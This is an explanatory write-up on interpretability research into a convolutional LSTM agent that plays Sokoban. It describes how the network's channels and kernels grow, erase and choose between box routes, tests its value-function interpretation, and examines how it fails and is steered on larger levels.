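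The combined-plan channels are a larger gap, because they make up half of the path channels and don't fit the simple definition. One responds to box moves down, agent moves down and box moves up, with different weights and signs. Another marks all box moves in the near future, regardless of direction. According to the notes, a third covers all possible paths to the targets and is "probably doing search" in the first few steps. If so, this channel would be a good place to look for alternative plans held at the same time, but the guess is only a remark in a table.

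The channels also don't explain how the agent divides its time between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can follow each box's planned route and how the next move is extracted, but they can't yet say what makes the agent switch.

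## The kernels that extend a path

The path channels show where the network stores a route, but not how the route forms. The probe drawings suggested that routes grow from boxes and targets. The weights offer a better test of this because the network uses the same kernels on every level. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the kernels that connect FAR.AI's path channels to the board and to one another. They found kernels that start short segments of a route, kernels that lengthen a segment in a straight line, weaker kernels that turn it, and negative signals that stop it.

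### Starting at boxes and targets

The encoder and the gate kernels that follow it combine into a single 9×9 kernel for each colour. Except near the edge of the board, this kernel shows exactly how an object at any nearby position raises or lowers a path channel's gate.

In the bottom layer, most box-movement channels respond to objects a few squares away. A typical right channel becomes active at a square if a box is a few squares to its left or a target is a few squares to its right. This produces a short segment of active squares leading away from each box and another leading up to each target. The first segment shows where the box would go if the agent kept pushing it right. The second marks the squares from which a box could reach the target by moving right. One right channel, L0H17, instead starts segments only on the squares of the box and the agent.

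The agent's position can start a segment in a channel for box moves, plausibly because an agent standing to the left of a box can push it right without walking round it first.

Walls have little effect on these first segments. Each 9×9 kernel computes a weighted sum, so a target three squares to the right adds the same amount whether or not a wall is in between. Walls are black in the image that Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network, so a wall square adds zero to the sum. The network can detect a wall only by the absence of the floor's brightness. For example, a positive weight on blue, which is high only on empty squares, combined with a negative constant would give a negative value on walls. The gates multiply several of these sums, which makes the network somewhat more selective, but a first segment could still run into a wall.

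The encoder can also start segments in all four directions from each box and target, so with four boxes and four targets it could start up to 32 at once. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow in parallel in the Cambridge agent, and suggest that the agent learned to do this because it is more efficient. But parallel growth doesn't need a separate explanation. A convolution applies the same kernel at every square, so any network that extends one route this way will extend them all.

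Every layer receives the encoder's output at every tick. As long as the boxes and targets stay where they are, the network uses this input to renew the starting segments, so they don't depend on memory.

### Straight on and round corners

The linear plan extension kernels lengthen a segment by one square along its existing direction. In a right channel, the forward version has its main weight on the left-hand neighbour. If the plan pushes a box right from one square, the box will arrive at the next, so the kernel marks that square "right" as well. The backward version has its main weight on the right-hand neighbour. If a route goes right from a square, a box could have reached that square from the left, so the kernel marks the square on the left.

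The turn plan extension kernels connect channels for different directions. A kernel from the right channel to the down channel needs two weights, because it can extend a route at either end:

- **On the left-hand neighbour:** a box that arrives from the left turns down. This extends a route forward.
- **On the neighbour below:** a route goes right from the square below, and a box could have reached that square by moving down. This extends a route backward.

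Both weights fit into the same 3×3 kernel. This explains why Taufeeque and colleagues found separate forward and backward kernels for extending a path straight but a single kernel for turns in both directions.

The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so the network tends to extend a route straight until something stops it. Taufeeque and colleagues say in their slides that turns appear near walls and next to squares that already hold a perpendicular move.

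The gates probably increase this preference. For small inputs, the new activation is close to the product of the inputs to $o$ and $i$, scaled by $j$. If a turn kernel is half as strong as a linear kernel in both gates, it produces an activation about a quarter as strong.

Pushing a box in a straight line takes the agent fewer steps than turning it, though the rules of Sokoban don't otherwise favour straight lines. After a push, the agent is already in position to push again in the same direction. To turn the box, it has to walk at least two more squares, which adds at least 0.2 in step penalties. Training may have made the linear kernels stronger for this reason.

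The agent-movement channels have forward and backward kernels of their own, which extend the agent's walking routes in the same way.

### Stopping a route

Without a stopping signal, a linear kernel would continue a route past the target and through walls. Taufeeque and colleagues show how the network prevents this in L1H13, a right channel in the middle layer. They took a level where L0H17, the right channel in the layer below, already held a finished route, and calculated what the extension kernels added to L1H13's output gate. The kernels extended the route too far at both ends. Negative input from the encoder and the channels that mark targets cancelled the excess.

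At the target end, the excess falls on the target's own square, which has to stay inactive so that the box stops there. The paper is less clear about the box's end. A caption puts the excess on the box's square, but an appendix describes negative input on the agent and on the square to the left of the box. The appendix is more plausible, because the box's square has to stay active for the agent to push the box off it.

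Walls also contribute negative input. In the long-term right channel L2H9, the output gate is strongly negative on wall squares. If the negative input is strong enough, the activation itself becomes negative, and the extension kernels can then erase the route by carrying the negative value back along it.

### A worked example

A small board shows how these parts work together. The weights are made up for illustration. The box B has to move right four times and then down twice to reach the target T. Each # marks a wall, and walls also surround the board.

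```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  B  .  .  .  .
#  #  #  #  #  .
#  #  #  #  #  T
```

Let $R$ be the right channel and $D$ the down channel. At each update, every square $s$ gets a new value from its own old value and its neighbours' old values:

$$R'(s) = R(s) + 0.8\,R(\text{left}) + 0.8\,R(\text{right}) + 0.4\,D(\text{right}) - 2\,S_R(s)$$

$$D'(s) = D(s) + 0.8\,D(\text{above}) + 0.8\,D(\text{below}) + 0.4\,R(\text{left}) - 2\,S_D(s)$$

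The weights of 0.8 extend a route in a straight line, both forward and backward, and the weights of 0.4 turn it. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The stopping signal $S$ is 1 on walls, on the target, on the square behind the box, and on any square from which a push in that channel's direction would hit a wall. It is 0 on all other squares.

The example leaves out the up and left channels, the turns from down to right, and the multiplication of gates. It also starts with one active square at each end, while the real encoder can mark several. Dots in the maps stand for 0.

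```
start
right channel                     down channel
.    .    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    .
.    1    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    .
.    .    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    1
.    .    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    .
```

after update 1
right channel                     down channel
.    .    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    .
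.    1    0.8  .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    0.8
.    .    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    1
.    .    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    .

after update 2
right channel                     down channel
.    .    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    0.64
.    1    1    0.64 0.32 .        .    .    .    .    .    1
.    .    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    1
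.    .    .    .    .    .        .    .    .    .    .    .
```

In the first update, the segment from the box grows one square to the right, and the segment from the target grows one square up, to the corner. The backward weight also adds 0.8 to the square behind the box, and the forward weight adds 0.8 to the target, but the stopping signal cancels both. A turn weight adds 0.4 to the down channel on the square to the right of the box, but this disappears too because there is a wall below that square.

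In the second update, the segment from the box advances again, with a value of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the segment from the target extends backward around the corner. The down value at the corner was 0.8, so the square to its left gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in the right channel. The two segments now form an unbroken chain of moves from the box to the target. A third update raises every square on the route to 1.

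On a route with one corner, the turn weights save only one update. Without them, the segment from the box would reach the square beside the corner in the third update, and the two straight segments would join at a right angle. Turns are essential on routes with two or more corners, because the middle segments begin at neither a box nor a target and only a turn can start them.

The 0.64 above the corner is off the route, and it appears because nothing stopped the segment from the target from continuing straight up. This will happen at any corner that the agent can push a box round, since that square must be floor for the agent to stand behind the box. The extra value does no harm unless a box is on the square, but it would grow to 1 in the third update and start a new turn along the top row. A network that works this way therefore also needs a way to remove or ignore segments that lead nowhere.

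### Copies in several layers

If only one layer had a right channel, routes to the right could grow by at most one square per tick, or three per step. With a right channel in every layer, each layer can extend what the previous layer computed, so these routes can grow by up to nine squares per step.

The published labels suggest that the network can do this for only two of the four directions. The table counts the box-movement channels in each layer.

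| Direction | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Left | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A route that goes down can pass from the bottom layer to the middle layer, but the top layer has no down channel that can return it to the bottom layer. The middle layer has no channel for routes that go up. With these channels alone, vertical routes would grow by only about one square per tick.

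The combined-plan channels may fill the gaps. The informal notes describe one in the top layer that marks box moves to the right and down, and one in the middle layer that marks all box moves in the near future. If they don't fill the gaps completely, routes should grow faster sideways than up or down, so comparing those speeds would test the account.

Taufeeque and colleagues support the speed advantage with the 20×20 level where the plan grew 7 to 10 squares from each end in either four steps or four ticks. A single channel could have covered this distance in four steps, which contain twelve ticks. In four ticks, it could have reached at most seven squares, with four from the 9×9 kernel at the first tick and one more at each of the next three, so reaching ten would require growth in more than one layer. The observation is therefore good evidence for the benefit of extra channels only if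 the growth took four ticks.

### A partial transition model

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the kernels represent part of a learned transition model. Pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and the forward kernel applies this same displacement. The backward kernel applies the reverse displacement, from the square where a box arrives to the square it came from. The stopping signals add the constraint that a box can't enter a wall.

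The architecture supplies some of this knowledge. A 3×3 kernel can't move anything further than one square, so the network didn't have to learn that a push moves a box only one square. But each kernel has nine positions for its weights, and training put the main weights of the averaged kernels on the neighbours that match the direction of the push.

The kernels leave out much of what a full transition model of Sokoban would contain. A full model would give the positions of the agent and all the boxes after any move. The extension kernels move a mark for a possible push from one square to the next, and no channel needs to represent the whole board ten moves ahead. The stopping signals come mainly from the current board, so a box can block a planned route even if the agent will have moved that box by the time it gets there.

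The kernels also don't check whether the agent can get to the side it has to push from. In the worked example, suppose the square above the corner were a wall. The two segments would join the same way, but the agent couldn't stand above the box to push it down, and the level would be unsolvable.

The Cambridge agent makes this kind of mistake early in its planning. Bush and colleagues show five hand-built levels where the network first plans a route that includes a push the agent can't make, then replaces it. In one, the route takes a box up through a corridor, but the agent can't get below the box at the entrance. The network replaced the route at the next tick in one level and over several steps in others.

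We would expect such mistakes from a method that first extends routes by box displacement alone, but they come from a different agent and only from selected levels. The corrections also show that information about the agent's access eventually reaches the plan, though the extension kernels don't explain how. A 3×3 kernel could detect a wall directly behind a box, but working out whether the agent can walk round to that side requires finding a separate route for the agent.

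The kernels contain more than a transition model. The rules allow a box to turn as readily as to continue straight, provided the agent can get behind it, but the linear kernels are stronger than the turning ones. This difference encodes which moves to try first. Conventional search programs keep that ordering separate from their model of the game, while this network stores both in the same weights.

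Taufeeque and colleagues define a transition model as the part of a search algorithm that specifies which states a given action can lead to from the current one. The kernels fit this definition fairly well if a state is the square a single box occupies, but not if it is the whole board. The conference abstract's phrase "part of a learned transition model" is more accurate than the heading "Transition (world) model" in the group's slides.

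### How regular the kernels are

The clean kernels in the paper are averages over many connections. For downward pushes alone, the bottom and middle layers have three channels each, which makes nine pairs. Each pair has a separate kernel for each of the four gates, so 36 kernels connect the down channels of these two layers. Another 36 connect the middle layer's down channels to themselves at the next tick.

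Taufeeque and colleagues also published the individual down-to-down kernels, after correcting for the channels' offsets from the board. They say that many show the ideal pattern but most don't. Many of the others have the main weight in the wrong place or large weights on extra squares.

This weakens the account somewhat. An average can show a clear pattern because every kernel contains a faint version of it, or because a few strong kernels contain it and the rest do something else. The network would tend to extend routes in both cases, but stopping this would require changing different weights. Some of the irregular kernels may also have other functions, such as copying a route between layers without lengthening it.

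Some of the variety comes from the offsets between channels, which limit what each kernel can do. According to the published offsets, the down channel L0H20 stores each planned push one square too high, while L1H17 stores it in the correct place. To extend a route down by one square, a kernel from L0H20 to L1H17 would have to read a value from two squares above, which is outside its 3×3 range, so it can only copy the route or extend it backward. Between L0H14 and L1H19 the offset is reversed, so the kernel can copy the route or extend it forward but not backward. These kernels would therefore differ even if training had produced the best possible weights.

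Weights alone also can't show how far a route will grow on a particular board, because this depends on the gates, the stopping signals and the competition between directions. The growth seen in the activations fits the kernels well, and multiplying the recurrent weights by a constant makes routes reach further on large boards. But this changes all the recurrent kernels, including those not involved in extending a path.

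#### Other training runs

The group analysed the channels and kernels of only one network, the run "bkynosqi", which is listed as the best DRC(3,3) in *Trained learned planners*, the public collection of trained networks. A network chosen for its performance could be unusual, and training from different random starting weights could have produced another method.

Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that their results apply to any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban without a model, but they say they can't prove it. They argue from the fact that the networks trained independently for several papers perform similarly and also benefit from extra thinking time. This is weak support, because networks with different kernels could have both traits.

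The Cambridge agent is better evidence, because its routes appear to grow in the same way even though its encoder, input and amount of training are different. But Bush and colleagues studied its activations, not its kernels. Comparing its weights would show whether the same kernels are responsible.

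## How the network drops a path and chooses between two

The extension kernels lengthen a segment until something stops it, so some segments run into dead ends and some boxes get two routes to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues found a mechanism for each case. Negative activations erase a segment that has hit a wall. When two routes leave the same square, the channels for the two directions inhibit each other until only one stays active. They argue that these mechanisms make the activations work like a value function, an estimate of how much reward each choice leads to, but the evidence for this comparison is much weaker than the evidence for the mechanisms.

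### Erasing a dead end

In the worked example with one corner, the stopping signal only kept the next square at 0, and the rest of the segment remained. The network removes a segment that leads nowhere by using negative values. A kernel multiplies negative numbers the same way as positive ones, so the kernels that lengthen a path can also carry a negative value along it.

Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20×20 level with three decision points, D1, D2 and D3. The sketch is a much smaller version that leaves out the floor where the agent stands to push. B is the box and T is the target.

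```
#   #   #   #   #   #
#   D3  .   .   D2  #
#   #   #   #   .   #
#   B   .   .   D1  #
#   #   #   #   .   #
#   #   #   #   T   #
```

The segment from the target grows backwards, so it extends upward in a down channel. At D1 it could turn left into a right channel, but it continues upward because the linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels. At D2 it hits a wall and turns left into L2H9, a right channel, where it grows until it hits another wall at D3.

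The activation of L2H9 becomes strongly negative at D3. The backward kernel had extended the segment left by copying each value to the square on its left. The forward kernel copies values to the right, so it now carries the negative value from D3 back towards D2. This weakens the down activation at D1, and the right channel becomes active there instead. The new branch grows left from D1 and meets the segment from the box.

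The pictures of L2H9 show the negative value at D3 during step 5 and the finished route at the same tick of step 9, so the correction took up to 12 ticks. Without thinking steps, the agent makes four moves in that time, and a correction can come too late to prevent a bad push.

#### How a wall makes the channel negative

The negative value comes from the output gate $o$. If we again leave out the old cell state, the activation is roughly

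$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(i \odot j).$$

An arriving segment raises both $i$ and $o$, but on wall squares $o$ also receives a strong negative input. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the segment adds 0.8 to the input of each of these gates, the wall adds −2 to the input of $o$, and $j$ is 0.9. Then

$$h_{\text{floor}} = \tanh(0.8)\,\tanh(0.9\tanh 0.8) \approx 0.36,$$

$$h_{\text{wall}} = \tanh(0.8-2)\,\tanh(0.9\tanh 0.8) \approx -0.45.$$

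The same segment produces a positive value on floor and a larger negative value on a wall. If no segment reaches the wall, $i$ stays near 0 and so does $h$. This would explain why walls don't send negative values across the whole board.

The floor square beside the wall now has −0.45 on one side and the rest of the segment, at about 0.36, on the other. If the forward and backward kernels are equally strong, the two inputs roughly cancel, leaving a small negative sum, and the segment begins to fade from its far end. For the floor square itself to become clearly negative, only one of $i$ and $o$ can change sign, because if both became negative, their product would be positive again.

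#### Testing the mechanism

To check that the negative value causes the retreat, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The segment no longer faded, and the network planned a route through the wall.

They then searched 512 levels for similar events, where the activation of a planned square fell by more than half in one step after the activation of a neighbouring square in the same channel had become negative. They made the neighbour's activation positive and counted a success if the planned square's activation no longer weakened.

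| Channels | Successful interventions |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9% ± 3.3 |

The group attributes the gap to other uses of negative activations in short-term channels, such as in the competition between directions and in rules of thumb that prevent deadlocks. If one of these caused the drop, making the neighbour positive wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The group expects that filtering out such cases would raise the score.

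This is plausible because L2H9 is a long-term channel, and long-term channels hold plans for the distant future, which the network has more time to revise. But about half of the drops still happened when the neighbour was positive, so the short-term result remains weak until someone does the filtering.

The test is also too easy to pass. Taking the absolute value replaces a negative input with an equally large positive one. The extension kernels would carry this value into the planned square and help to keep it active, whatever caused the original drop. Setting the neighbour to 0 would remove the negative input without adding a positive one. Because the group selected only drops that followed a negative neighbour, the score also doesn't measure what share of all dropped paths this mechanism explains.

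A network with this mechanism should find a new route when a wall appears across the old one, as the Cambridge agent did in all five levels where Bush and colleagues added such a wall. But that agent also corrected routes that failed because it couldn't get behind a box. A segment on such a route may never run into a wall, so backing away from walls can't fully explain the agent's corrections.

#### Comparison with ordinary backtracking

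According to the conference abstract, the negative value removes "the last few steps" of a path, in a form of backtracking. A conventional backtracking program returns to its most recent decision and records which branch failed, so that it won't try it again. The path channels have no obvious place for such a record. Once the segment has faded, it no longer reaches D3, so the negative value there should fade too. The linear kernels could then extend the old branch upward from D1 again. Something has to keep the new branch in place, and competition between the directions at D1 could do this.

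How often the network needs to backtrack also depends on how well it initially chooses branches. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that plans tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, if the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. They don't know what causes this.

### Competition between directions

A box can leave its square in only one direction at a time. To see how the network chooses a direction, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box had two equally good routes: down then right, or right then down. By the second tick, the encoder had started both routes, and the down and right channels had similar activations on the box's square. Both routes kept growing, but by the end of the second step the down channel had suppressed the right channel on that square.

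The group calls this a winner-takes-all mechanism. On average, the kernels between the short-term channels add a channel's own value at a square and subtract the values of the channels for the other three directions. A small lead therefore grows, because the stronger channel lowers the weaker one more than the weaker one lowers it.

A made-up example with two channels shows the effect. Let $D$ and $R$ be the down and right activations on the box's square. Each also receives 0.3 per update from the route it belongs to:

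$$D' = 1.1D - 0.5R + 0.3, \qquad R' = 1.0R - 0.5D + 0.3.$$

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

The two directions start equal, and down wins only because its weight on itself is 1.1 instead of 1.0. In the trained network, too, the down channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the right channels do, which breaks the tie. Nothing in the rules of Sokoban favours down over right, so this bias is probably an accident of training. It does no harm when the routes are equally good.

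Without the two terms of −0.5, both values in the example would reach 1 after two updates and stay there. Taufeeque and colleagues did the equivalent in the network by setting the kernels between the down and right box channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active. This is good evidence that the network uses these kernels to choose between routes, although it comes from a single level built for this test.

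In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans change but found no evidence that the network held several plans at once. In this level, the network held two plans for the same box, at least briefly, and the later study identifies the weights that removed one of them.

#### Limits of the competition

Taufeeque and colleagues say that in the 20×20 level, the down channel won at D1 through the winner-takes-all mechanism. But the right channel they show, L2H9, is long-term, and long-term channels are exempt from that competition. Short-term right channels may have competed at D1 instead. The weak turn kernels could also explain the first choice without any competition.

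The channels compete only at individual squares. Two boxes with routes to the same target may have no square in common except the target, which stays inactive in all the box channels. The routes then never compete. This may be why FAR.AI's agent can get stuck on a level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, where it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. They compare the failure to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planner that handles its goals separately undoes one while pursuing another. The Cambridge agent reassigned a box in a similar conflict, so some networks of this kind can resolve such conflicts, at least on some levels.

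Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network picks, even when the change doesn't affect which plan is best. They can't explain this behaviour. Competition between routes may be the cause, because when two routes are almost equally strong, a tiny change in the input could reverse the result.

### Does a stronger activation mean a better route?

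Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function because an activation's strength determines which branch survives, and because the extension kernels spread that strength along a path. For the comparison to hold, a stronger activation should also mean more expected reward. They tested this on a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Before the agent started, they placed both routes in the network's hidden state with a few squares missing near the target.

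| Missing from the 13-square route | Missing from the 7-square route | Route that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 2 squares | 13 squares |
| 3 squares | 2 squares | 7 squares |

When each route was missing two squares, the network completed both and then removed the shorter one. The longer route reached the target with a higher activation because the linear kernels extended it. When the longer route had one more missing square, the network kept the shorter one instead.

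Exact values would favour the shorter route in both cases. Suppose this is the only box, so that the last push earns 1 for the target and 10 for the level. If each square takes one step, the cost per step is 0.1 and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.97$, a route of $n$ squares is worth

$$V(n) = 11\gamma^{\,n-1} - 0.1\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k.$$

This gives 8.52 for the 7-square route and 6.54 for the 13-square route. Without discounting, the shorter route would still be better by 0.6. The calculation leaves out the steps the agent takes to walk around the box at corners, which number at least two per corner. These extra steps could cancel the difference only if the shorter route had at least three more corners than the longer one.

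The group had to edit the hidden state to get this result, and we might suspect that any planner would make mistakes if someone tampered with its memory. Value iteration, however, recovers from a bad start. If $V_0$ is any set of starting values and $V^*$ the correct set, then after $k$ sweeps

$$\max_s |V_k(s)-V^*(s)| \le \gamma^k \max_s |V_0(s)-V^*(s)|.$$

The network's final choice depends on its starting values, whereas a method whose error shrinks towards zero reaches the same choice from any starting values. Both versions of the experiment used the same board, and a difference of one stored square decided which route survived.

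#### Why the network usually takes the shorter route

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network favours whichever valid plan it can complete first. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter route, because both routes start growing at about the same time. If each grows by one square per update from both ends, a 7-square route needs four updates and a 13-square route needs seven. By the time the longer route connects, the shorter one has begun to suppress it.

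In Sokoban this is a good substitute for adding up costs, since every step has the same cost. The two methods would differ more on a board where the cost varied from square to square. They can also differ in ordinary Sokoban if a shorter route has more corners, which slow propagation, or if the network first has to back out of a dead end.

The experiment uses only one level and doesn't fully separate the effects of route length and shape. With two squares missing from each route, the network chose the longer one because of how it approached the target. A level where both routes ended in the same shape would be a cleaner test. The result still shows that the activations don't reliably rank routes by length.

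The corridor with two rewards gave another way to distinguish value iteration from a network that keeps the first complete path. Under value iteration, square B switched from the nearer reward to the larger one once information about the larger one arrived. A network that kept the first path would never switch. When Bush and colleagues opened a shortcut during play, the Cambridge agent switched to it in three levels and kept the longer route in two. That agent therefore sometimes replaces a finished route when a better one becomes available, but not always.

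### The search for plan values with probes

Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier trained probes on the network's own estimate of future reward, and those probes are also relevant to this question. The table gives the share of the variance that each kind of probe explained at each layer.

| Probe input | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| A whole layer | 97.7–99.7% |
| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
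| A single square | 41.0–79.2% |

The whole-layer probes probably only counted the squares on the planned path. The single-square probes could have picked out the values of different plans, but the group found no sign that they did. Partly for this reason, the group concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

The low confidence is appropriate because the probes were trained on a single number for the whole position, with no values for plans the network had rejected. A better test would force the agent to follow each of two routes, record the rewards, and train a probe to predict the difference before the agent chose. The two-route experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the stored paths and shows which one the network chooses.

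The network's value output seems to take path length into account. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would let it subtract the penalty for the remaining steps. But the value readout sends nothing back to the recurrent layers, so it can't affect which of two paths they choose.

### Comparison with a Bellman backup

A Bellman backup is the update that value iteration repeats. The path channels share some of its features.

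| Feature | Bellman backup | Path channels |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of good outcomes | High values pass back from later states | Positive activations spread back from targets |
| Spread of bad outcomes | Low values pass back from later states | Negative activations spread back from walls |
| Choice of move | Maximum over the values of the moves | Inhibition between directions |
| Cost of each step | Included in the value | Not included, though longer routes take longer to connect |
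| Effect of the starting state | Disappears with repeated updates | Can decide which route survives |

The network spreads activation locally and chooses between moves by competition, but it has no accumulated cost and no explicit maximum over the values of the next states. A maximum would pass the best move's value to the previous square unchanged except for the reward and the discount. The winner-takes-all mechanism strengthens the winner and weakens the others, so the activations no longer measure how good each option was. On the level with two equal routes, exact values for down and right would stay equal, but the network drives the activation for one of them towards zero. After the competition, the activations are more like a record of which move to make than an estimate of each move's value.

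Activations also spread forward from boxes, which has no counterpart in a Bellman backup. The value of a state depends only on what can happen from there onward. A square in a path channel can become active just because a box could reach it, before any connection to a target exists, so a high activation at that stage can't mean that the route leads to a reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the activations don't capture the length of a plan, but they still call them a value function and rely on this when they describe the network as a mesa-optimizer. They are more careful later. In the conference slides they call the activations "sort of a value function", and in the conference abstract they claim only that the network has part of a transition model and a form of backtracking.

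## Levels larger than those in training

The kernels that extend a path are the same at every square, so they should also work on larger boards. Testing the network on such boards shows whether a path can keep growing beyond the distances in the training levels. But FAR.AI's agent can't run on a larger board without changes, because its readout takes exactly 3,200 inputs and a 20×20 board would supply 12,800.

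### Replacing the readout

Taufeeque and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the readout with a small action probe. By the last tick, the top layer already marks the next move across the whole board, so the probe has little to work out. For each move $a$, it uses 32 weights $w_a$ to turn the hidden state at a square $s$ into a score, $p_a(s) = w_a \cdot h(s)$. It then combines the scores from all the squares:

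$$z_a = 1.21\,\operatorname{mean}_s\, p_a(s) \;-\; 0.06\,\max_s\, p_a(s) \;+\; 0.21\,q_a \;+\; b_a.$$

Here $q_a$ is the share of squares with a positive score and $b_a$ is a constant for each move. The agent makes the move with the highest $z_a$. The probe has 135 parameters (128 weights for the scores, three for combining them and four constants), while the readout it replaces has more than 800,000.

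The average has by far the largest weight, which suits larger boards. A pooled-next-action channel is active on every square, so its average should be about the same on a 40×40 board as on a 10×10 board. If the network marked the move only on the agent's square, that square's share of the average would drop from 1/100 to 1/1,600.

The group fitted the combination to imitate the original readout on 3,000 Boxoban levels. On medium validation levels, the probe chose the same move as the readout 77.9 per cent of the time. If the disagreements were independent, the probe would match the readout for 30 moves in a row only about once in 1,800 attempts. The probe can still be useful because the network plans again after every move, so it can recover from a harmless detour, and many of the disagreements are probably between equally good moves. A wrong push is more serious, so some of the failures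 on larger boards could come from the probe, even where the network's plan is good.

### Which larger levels the network solves

Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network with this probe on a public collection of Sokoban levels assembled by Borgar Þorsteinsson. They allowed 1,000 moves per level on large boards instead of the usual 120.

| Size of level | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10×10 | 486 | 221 (45%) |
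| More than 10 squares in one direction | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| More than 10 squares in both directions | 484 | 64 (13%) |

One of the solved levels is a 13×17 board from XSokoban, a set of difficult levels. The largest measure 18×21 and 14×27, each with 378 squares, nearly four times the area of a training level. Some of the solved levels also have more than four boxes. The network's success on these levels without retraining is good evidence that its convolutional layers do most of the planning and that what they learned doesn't depend on one board size.

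The table is a poor measure of the effect of size, because the larger levels also tend to be harder in other ways. The network solved 87 per cent of a collection made for children, in which no level has more than five boxes. It solved none of the 40 levels in another collection, Nabokosmos, although no level there is more than ten squares in both directions. Judging by the published percentages, three fairly easy collections account for nearly all the solved levels in the bottom row. The collections the network failed on were also difficult for Taufeeque and colleagues.

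The paper tests up to 128 thinking steps at the start of each level. It says that most collections benefited from two to four steps and no more, although in its table four collections did best with 16 or 64. These differences are small, between one and four levels per collection.

One XSokoban level needed 128 thinking steps, or 1,152 layer updates. The largest XSokoban level that the network solved has only 247 squares, so the network can't have spent all those updates extending a single path once. It may have built and dropped many paths before finding one that worked. The network solved another level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

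### Long paths that defeat it

Taufeeque and colleagues built large but simple levels to separate size from difficulty. In a zig-zag level, the agent must move boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right, through a series of vertical lanes. A person can see the route at once. The network solved every zig-zag level up to 15×15, which has five lanes, and failed every level from 16×16 upwards.

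The network had similar trouble with the level from the previous section where a path runs into a dead end and has to back out. Taufeeque and colleagues report in their later paper that it solves this level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40.

Extra thinking time made no difference on the larger zig-zags, so a lack of time for the path to propagate can't be the only problem there. Thinking steps did help the Cambridge agent in Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, but those corridors were at most 14 squares long.

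Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause by looking at the box-movement channels on a 40×40 board. The activation fades as the path gets longer, and the plan doesn't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The unexplained tendency of plans to grow towards nearby boxes and targets has the same range, so the fading may limit it too.

#### A simple model of fading

Suppose each square passes on a fixed fraction $g$ of the activation it receives. A path that starts with an activation of 1 then has an activation of

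$$x_n = g^n$$

after $n$ squares. With $g = 0.9$, 0.21 remains after 15 squares and only 0.04 after 30. Thinking steps don't change this. They give the signal time to travel, but it still loses a tenth of its strength at every square.

The signal in flood fill doesn't fade, because a steep threshold restores it to full strength at every square. The trained network evidently has no mechanism that restores a weak path as fully. It had little need for such a mechanism in training, because boxes and targets are never far apart on an 8×8 playing area. Taufeeque and colleagues also attribute the fading to the small training levels.

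In this model, stronger kernels would fix the problem. The table shows what happens if $g$ starts at 0.9 and the kernels are multiplied by 1.2 or 1.4.

| Multiplier | $g$ | Activation after 15 squares | Activation after 30 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 1.26 | 32 | 1,026 |

In the network, $\tanh$ keeps activations between −1 and 1, so the large numbers only mean that the path stays at full strength. But a stray activation of 0.01 would also reach full strength, after 60 squares at $g = 1.08$ and after only 20 at $g = 1.26$. Fading is therefore useful because it removes activations that nothing else supports. A network with stronger kernels could plan longer paths, but wrong paths would be harder to remove.

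### Weight steering

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied some of the trained network's kernels by 1.2. These kernels, $W_{gh_1}^d$ and $W_{gh_2}^d$ in the ConvLSTM equations, are applied to hidden states from the layer below and from the same layer at the previous tick. If the factor applies to all four gates in all three layers, it changes 221,184 weights, about half of those in the ConvLSTM layers. They did not change the encoder's kernels.

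| Level | Largest size solved before steering | Largest size solved after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Zig-zag | 15×15 | 25×25 |
| Backtracking | 20×20 | 40×40 |

In pictures of the 40×40 level, the steered network's path stays active over a much greater distance than the original network's path, which has faded by step 50. The steered agent is halfway through the level after 100 steps.

This is strong evidence that fading caused the failures. After the group saw the activation fade and changed the strength of the kernels that carry it, the network solved levels that it had always failed. Damage to a network can make it fail for many reasons, but a single multiplier is unlikely to make it solve a 40×40 level by accident. The result also makes it unlikely that the action probe caused these failures, since the steered network used the same kind of probe.

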